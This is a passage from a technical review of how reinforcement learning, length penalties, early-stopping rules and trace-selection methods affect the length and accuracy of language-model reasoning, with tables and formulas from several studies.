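| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can therefore cut a model's output by more than half. Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy held steady or improved, but it fell by one to three points on all three mathematics sets. They also chose which version of the model to report partly for its short responses. The large gain on MMLU may come partly from the model learning to put its answers in the required box, since its starting score was low for a multiple-choice test.

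### Can training find the best length by itself?

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning leads a model to the length with the highest accuracy. According to Papernotes' summary of their 2026 version, Wu and colleagues treat length as a choice among a few options. The model picks a number of steps, $N$, and gets a reward of 1 with probability $A(N)$, its accuracy at that length. If $\pi(N)$ is the probability of picking $N$, training changes the model's preference for $N$ in proportion to

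$$\pi(N)\left[A(N) - \bar{A}\right]$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy across its current choices. Lengths with above-average accuracy become more common, and the others become rarer.

Suppose the model starts by choosing 5, 12 and 24 steps equally often, with accuracies of 96%, 89% and 68%. The average is 84.3%, so training at first favours both 5 and 12 steps. As the model stops using 24 steps, the average rises above 89%, so 12 steps falls below average too, and eventually the model uses only 5.

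Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a small GPT-2 model that had learned to solve sums in 5, 12 or 24 steps. Afterwards, it almost always used 5 steps, the most accurate option. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on programming problems, and its responses got shorter as its accuracy rose.

The programming result has other possible explanations. A model that gets better at a task may reach the answer sooner. GRPO's division by length also favours short correct answers, so a model that answers correctly more often could write less even if a longer response would be just as accurate.

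*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) offers some support for Wu and colleagues' theory. It found that different reinforcement-learning algorithms led to similar final lengths for the same model and task. As the theory predicts, harder tasks led to longer responses and more capable models to shorter ones. But if the algorithms all averaged over tokens in the same way, a shared bias could also explain the similar lengths. The length at which training settles also isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

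Even if the argument is right for a single choice of length, several of its assumptions may fail in a real reasoning model:

- The best length has to be clearly better than the alternatives. If 2,000 and 6,000 tokens give the same accuracy, training has no reason to prefer the shorter trace, and the waste remains.
- The model has to try the best length often enough to learn from it. A preference changes in proportion to $\pi(N)$, so training barely affects a length that the model almost never uses.
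- Each question would need its own choice of length. In practice, one model learns from thousands of questions at once, and a habit of checking that helps on hard problems may carry over to easy ones.
- The training formula has to follow accuracy. Dividing by the length of each answer adds a preference that has nothing to do with accuracy.

### Training runs that missed the best length

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can make a model's responses too long. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, its responses were longer and less accurate on AIME 2024 than those of the best version trained with a penalty, although Qwen3-1.7B showed no such loss of accuracy.

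Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version whose reward encourages shorter answers on easy questions and longer ones on hard questions. The adjusted version gave answers that were 12% shorter and 1.85% more accurate, averaged over several test sets. To estimate the best length, they sampled 200 answers per question from a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and compared accuracy at different lengths. GRPO's answers tended to be too long on easy questions and too short on hard ones, as one would expect if a model learned general length habits rather than the best length for each question.

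The estimated best lengths come from samples that the model wrote freely, so they may partly reflect which attempts started well. Part of the gain from the adjusted reward may also come from giving the model more questions to learn from. Xia and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote less on questions they always got wrong than on those they got right about one time in five. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, but a reward that includes length still gives those attempts different scores.

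*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a larger effect from a length-based reward, with an improvement of 5.3 on AIME 2024 and 64% fewer tokens.

An outcome reward is the same thing as accuracy on the training questions, so if training had worked perfectly, none of these runs should have ended up less accurate on those questions than a shorter alternative. Either training was imperfect or something changed between training and testing. A biased formula, too few training steps or bad luck in a single run could leave a model at the wrong length. A length that works well on the training questions might also be wrong for AIME.

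### Habits from pretraining and imitation

Models show some of the behaviors behind long reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text. Liu and colleagues gave that base model 500 MATH questions and found many cases of self-correction, with words such as "wait" and "aha" and, in one response, the phrase "Wait, I'm overthinking."

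R1-Zero corrected itself more often than the base model on the same questions, so reinforcement learning seems to have increased a behavior the base model already had. Liu and colleagues found that responses with self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. But hard questions probably prompt more self-correction, so the comparison doesn't show that it is useless.

For distilled models, the stronger model's traces matter more. R1-Distill-1.5B had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet its correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens in Fatemi and colleagues' tests. Those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a conventional model with the same base, averaged 477. The distilled model probably solved more of the hard problems, so the sevenfold gap somewhat overstates the effect of distillation. But imitation alone is clearly enough to make a small model write long answers, and reinforcement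 learning then shortened them in the same experiments.

Zhai and colleagues argue that distilled models overthink because their teachers learned from rewards that ignored length. They ranked the seven MATH subjects by redundancy for each model. The rankings for R1 and the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.07 for R1 and Qwen3. Seven subjects is a small sample, but the result fits their argument.

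Imitation also trains different models on the same traces, regardless of what length suits each one. Wu and colleagues see this as a mismatch that reinforcement learning can correct. In their theory, a weaker model needs more steps than a stronger one, so if a small model copies a strong one, its reasoning could be too short for it in some places and full of needless checks in others.

### Training recipes in 2026

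The flaw in GRPO is now well known. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as established fixes. But researchers who report using "GRPO" may not have used the biased formula. Xia and colleagues, for example, write the objective without dividing by length.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a length penalty when training its 2025 model Kimi k1.5. Zhai and colleagues cite this model as an example when they claim that every modern training recipe they know of rewards correctness and ignores length, so their claim is too broad.

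OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the reward formulas for their current systems. The short reasoning traces of GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4.5 could come from a penalty on tokens, a corrected reward formula or concise training examples, and outsiders can't tell which from the traces alone.

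## Can a model be made to stop at the right time?

Researchers have tried to shorten reasoning by retraining models on shorter answers, by penalising length in reinforcement learning, by stopping a trace partway, and by sampling several traces and keeping the short ones. On MATH-500, the better methods save a third to a half of the tokens and lose little or no accuracy. Results on AIME and GPQA are more mixed.

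### Retraining on shorter answers

Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses. They had the model answer each problem in a mathematics set ten times and discarded the wrong answers. For each pair of training examples, they chose a short response to imitate and the longest response to avoid. They then trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, which makes the preferred response more probable than the other one.

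Even the shortest of the ten responses contained 2.5 solutions on average, so the researchers also tried trimming the responses in different ways. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Imitating the shortest response, with nothing to avoid | 93.2% | 2,360 |
| Pairs with the shortest response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
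| Pairs, trimmed after the first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Pairs, trimmed after the second correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Pairs, keeping further solutions only if they take a new approach | 91.8% | 1,286 |

They settled on trimming responses after the second correct solution, which leaves the model one check of its work. The resulting model answered one fewer question correctly out of 500 than the original. The paper reports a 48.6% token saving on MATH-500, the figure quoted earlier in this report, but the token counts in its results table give 44.7%. The 48.6% matches the saving on ASDIV, the easiest set.

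On GPQA, the retrained model used 35% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, it used 46% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. Each drop amounts to a single question, so neither result is a clear sign of harm on hard problems. But AIME has only 30 problems, so a real loss of several points could easily go undetected.

Training a model to imitate short responses had very little effect unless it was also given a long response to avoid. Hassid and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a conventional 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces generated by QwQ. Training on the shortest of ten traces per question, instead of a random one, made the model's reasoning on competition mathematics only 5.8% shorter and raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 57.9%.

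### Putting a price on length

Reinforcement learning can make length part of the reward. Nohara and colleagues, whose trained models supplied the accuracy curves discussed earlier, used several such penalties. One of them, RLOO-LP, lowers the reward for a correct answer if it is long compared with other correct answers to the same question:

$$R = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right]$$

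Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the answer's length, and the mean and standard deviation are of the correct answers' lengths. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and correct answers to a question average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct answer then earns 0.98 at 2,000 tokens, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.82 at 6,000, while a wrong answer earns 0.

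This penalty adapts to the question, since 4,000 tokens may be long for one problem and short for another. But an answer of average length always loses half of $\alpha$, however short the average has become. The model is therefore still pushed to write less than in its other attempts, even when its answers are already as short as they should be.

ALP, another of the penalties, charges a price per token that depends on how often the model gets the question right:

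$$R = c - \beta L \max\left(p, \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

The model makes $G$ attempts at the question, $p$ is the share that are correct, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the length penalty. With 16 attempts and a $\beta$ of 0.00001, a 5,000-token answer loses 0.05 on a question the model always gets right and 0.0125 on one it gets right a quarter of the time. The penalty is larger on easy questions because the model has little accuracy left to gain on them, while a hard question may need the extra tokens.

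GRPO can partly undo this protection. If the attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels the weight of the length penalty. Training would push the model towards short answers as strongly on a question it always gets wrong as on one it always gets right, unless these groups of attempts are left out, as in some versions.

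The main practical difficulty is choosing how strongly to penalize length. Nohara and colleagues got three penalties to work, and with each one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was most accurate at an intermediate length. The best setting differed between methods and models, and they had to find it by trial and error. They also tried a fourth method, GFPO, which filters training samples by length, but could not reproduce its shortening effect. On AIME 2025, two of their three models kept gaining accuracy with length, so shortening the answers clearly reduced accuracy.

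### A target length for each question

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate an optimal length for each question during training instead of searching for one penalty that suits them all. The model makes eight attempts at a question. They assume that the lengths of all attempts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with mean $\mu_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer of a given length is correct is proportional to the second curve divided by the first. If the correct answers are less spread out than the rest, this ratio peaks at

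$$L^* = \mu_2 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2 - 1}$$

Suppose all attempts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The target is then about 3,700 tokens, well below both averages. If the formula gives a length outside the range of the eight attempts, the method uses the length of the shortest or longest attempt instead. It then penalises only correct answers that are longer than the target.

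Eight attempts are very few for estimating two spreads, particularly when only two or three are correct. When the spreads are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can jump from one end of the range to the other. The target also comes from attempts that the model wrote freely, so lucky short attempts may pull it down. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curves are a strong idealisation.

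SmartThinker's second change addresses a side effect of fixed penalties. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct with 2,000 tokens each, one is correct with 10,000, and one is wrong. A fixed penalty of 0.00005 per token on correct answers gives rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The average is about 0.74, so the long correct answer scores below average and training makes it less likely, as it does the wrong one. SmartThinker sets the penalty for each group of attempts as high as it can without pushing any correct answer below the average. With a target of 2,000 tokens, the long answer here would receive a reward of 0.857, exactly the average, so training would not push the model toward or away from it.

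When all eight attempts are correct, the length penalty is therefore zero. SmartThinker does nothing to shorten reasoning on questions the model always gets right, where ALP's penalty is strongest and most of the waste occurs. Its savings on easy questions must come from habits the model learned on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

Those habits seem to carry over. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 were 51% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.5%. The table shows the results on AIME 2025.

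| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.2% | 25.0% | 15,199 | 8,431 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.0% | 40.8% | 14,829 | 9,277 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.2% | 71.7% | 21,662 | 13,761 |

The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 16.6% is a relative increase, from 35.0% to 40.8%. With four answers to each of 30 problems, that is seven more correct answers out of 120. The main comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of ordinary GRPO training, so some of the gain may come from additional training on mathematics.

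More aggressive targets did worse. ShorterBetter, an earlier method, aims for the length of the shortest correct attempt. It cut the 7-billion-parameter model's output to about 6,400 tokens on AIME 2025, but accuracy was 30.0%, five percentage points lower than before this training.

### Stopping a trace partway

A stopping rule ends a model's reasoning at run time without changing the model. In one common version, the software forces the model to answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks. The forced answers use extra tokens, and the model can also settle on a wrong answer. In the early-stopping test by Caldarella and colleagues, such a rule lowered accuracy by two to three points.

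Another signal is the model's confidence that it has finished. At the end of each step, a rule called ThinkBrake compares the log probabilities of the marker that ends the thinking and the most likely other token, and stops the trace when the difference is small enough. If the other token has a probability of 40% and the marker 10%, the difference between their logarithms is about 1.4, so a threshold of 1.5 would stop the trace but a threshold of 1 would not. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so the check adds little work.

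Software can also decide how much reasoning to allow before the model starts, either by choosing between full reasoning and none for a question or by setting a token limit. Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy each method could reach at every possible budget, using their measurements of accuracy when about 92,000 reasoning traces were cut off at successive points. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on average.

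| Decision | Share of full reasoning tokens needed to match 72.3% | Highest accuracy possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | About 81% |

The rows had to fall in this order, because any routing plan can also be written as a set of token limits, and any set of limits as a set of stopping points. The calculation shows how large the gaps between the rows are. Routing helps these models little because so many questions need some of the models' reasoning but not all of it. On AIME, for instance, the six models averaged 13% without thinking and 67% with it.

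A real system could not come close to the 14.2%. The ideal chooser is told which answers are right, so it can save tokens by skipping all reasoning on questions the model never solves. It can also select cuts where the model happened to guess right. These lucky guesses inflate the last row most, because there the chooser picks separately among many cuts for every trace.

The measured saving also excludes the tokens in the answer. After each cut, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens of answer, and the mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model whose thinking had been cut could continue working there. This probably explains how the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 82% of MATH-500 right with no thinking.

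Guan and colleagues then tested one published method of each type. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, Predictive Scheduling predicts a token budget, and ThinkBrake stops traces as they run. Each fell below the best possible curve for its type of decision. The main comparison shows the shortfall as curves and doesn't summarize it in a single number.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself. The researchers adapted all three methods to a common format, and they trained the budget predictor on the average best stopping point of individual traces, which isn't the same as the best shared limit. They also tested only one method of each type, so the results are weak evidence of what a better rule might achieve. A hard limit is risky in any case on difficult problems, where Lorup found accuracy still rising beyond 32,000 tokens.

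### Do models already signal that they are done?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models can already recognise when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling text hides this ability. When software draws one token at a time, a single unlikely draw can start another round of checking.

They replaced this with a search that keeps several partial traces at once. At each point, the search extends every trace with its most likely next tokens, then keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability:

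$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$, and $k$ is the number of tokens so far. A trace survives only if its text as a whole is likely under the model. The search ends when a surviving trace reaches the end-of-thinking marker.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 100 MATH-500 questions with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Ordinary sampling got 84% right with 3,419 tokens per response, while a search that kept four traces got 92% right with 2,609. When the search ranked traces by their newest token alone, accuracy fell to 79%. In the traces chosen by their average, the end marker became the top candidate almost as soon as it appeared among the options. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was confident about stopping.

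The experiment gives stronger evidence for shorter responses than for higher accuracy. The same model scores 91.6% on the full MATH-500 elsewhere in the paper, so the 84% may reflect this test's highly random sampling and 10,000-token limit. The shorter responses may also reflect selection, since a search over many traces tends to find attempts that went smoothly. A model can be confident at the end of a smooth attempt yet unable to tell, midway through a messy one, that it should stop. The experiment shows that the model can produce short, correct traces and that its own probabilities help to find them.

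Searching token by token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers developed SAGE, which extends traces by whole reasoning steps. When they used it in training, two of the eight attempts at each question came from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling, and the reward contained no length penalty. Because the SAGE attempts were shorter and more often right, they tended to score above average, and the model learned to write more like them.

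| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | None | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| R1-Distill-7B | GRPO | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| R1-Distill-7B | GRPO with SAGE | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with SAGE | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

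This comparison is cleaner than most because the models trained with and without SAGE differ only in where two of the eight attempts came from. Ordinary GRPO also shortened the responses, as in the experiments by Fatemi and colleagues, but SAGE shortened them much further at about the same accuracy. The largest saving on AIME 2025 came in a test using GSPO, a relative of GRPO, where Qwen3-8B halved its tokens and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 took 30.2 hours with SAGE and 27.1 without.

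Several rival methods in the same tests lost more accuracy when they cut tokens. LC-R1, for example, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 2,076 tokens on MATH-500, slightly fewer than SAGE, but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

### Choosing among several traces

Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest of several traces is often the best one, so they developed a method called short-m@k. The software starts $k$ traces of the same question in parallel and stops the rest as soon as $m$ have finished thinking. With five traces and $m$ set to 3, for example, it cuts off the two slowest. It then takes the most common answer among the $m$ finished traces, using the shortest trace to break a tie.

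Hassid and colleagues compared this with ordinary voting, which waits for all $k$ traces. At small budgets on competition mathematics, taking the first trace to finish matched ordinary voting with up to 40% fewer thinking tokens, but with more samples, ordinary voting overtook it for three of the four large models. Waiting for three traces beat ordinary voting at every budget and was up to 33% faster. For R1 at 100,000 tokens per question, the gain was about 4 points.

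These savings are relative to voting, which already uses many tokens. For R1-Distill-32B, the shortest of 20 traces averaged 5,791 tokens, so running all 20 until that one finished would take about 116,000 tokens, while a single ordinary trace took 11,218. The user would get an answer in about half the time, with accuracy of 60.0% instead of 55.5%, but the model would generate about ten times as many tokens.

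Because the method compares only attempts at the same question, hard problems still get longer traces. But its basic assumption holds less well on the hardest questions. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. In the hardest third of GPQA, correct traces were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models and equally long for R1. These averages give no reason to prefer short traces on the hardest questions, though they mix many questions and so don't prove that long traces are better on any one of them.

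Wu and colleagues' length-filtered vote samples many solutions to a question, groups them by length, and measures how much the answers within each group disagree. It then takes the most common answer from the groups whose answers agree most. Because it uses agreement as a stand-in for accuracy and doesn't assume that shorter is better, it can favour a middle length if accuracy follows an inverted-U curve. It saves no tokens, because the model has to finish every solution first. A group with only one or two solutions can also agree by chance, or because the model makes the same mistake each time.

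### What developers offer

Commercial controls are mostly simpler than these methods. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, let developers set a budget of thinking tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In this mode, the model decides when and how much to reason.

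The companies present routing and adaptive thinking as ways to match reasoning to the difficulty of a request, but independent tests are needed to show how often these features do so. The tests described earlier mainly cover effort settings, although GPT-5.2 did adjust its reasoning to the difficulty of small computing problems.

Guan and colleagues' best-case figures suggest that choosing between full reasoning and none can't save much, but each figure comes from a single open model with its thinking switched on or off. A commercial router can send easy requests to a different model that answers well without a long trace, so it may save more. An effort setting is cruder, because a developer often chooses one level for a whole application before knowing how hard each request will be.
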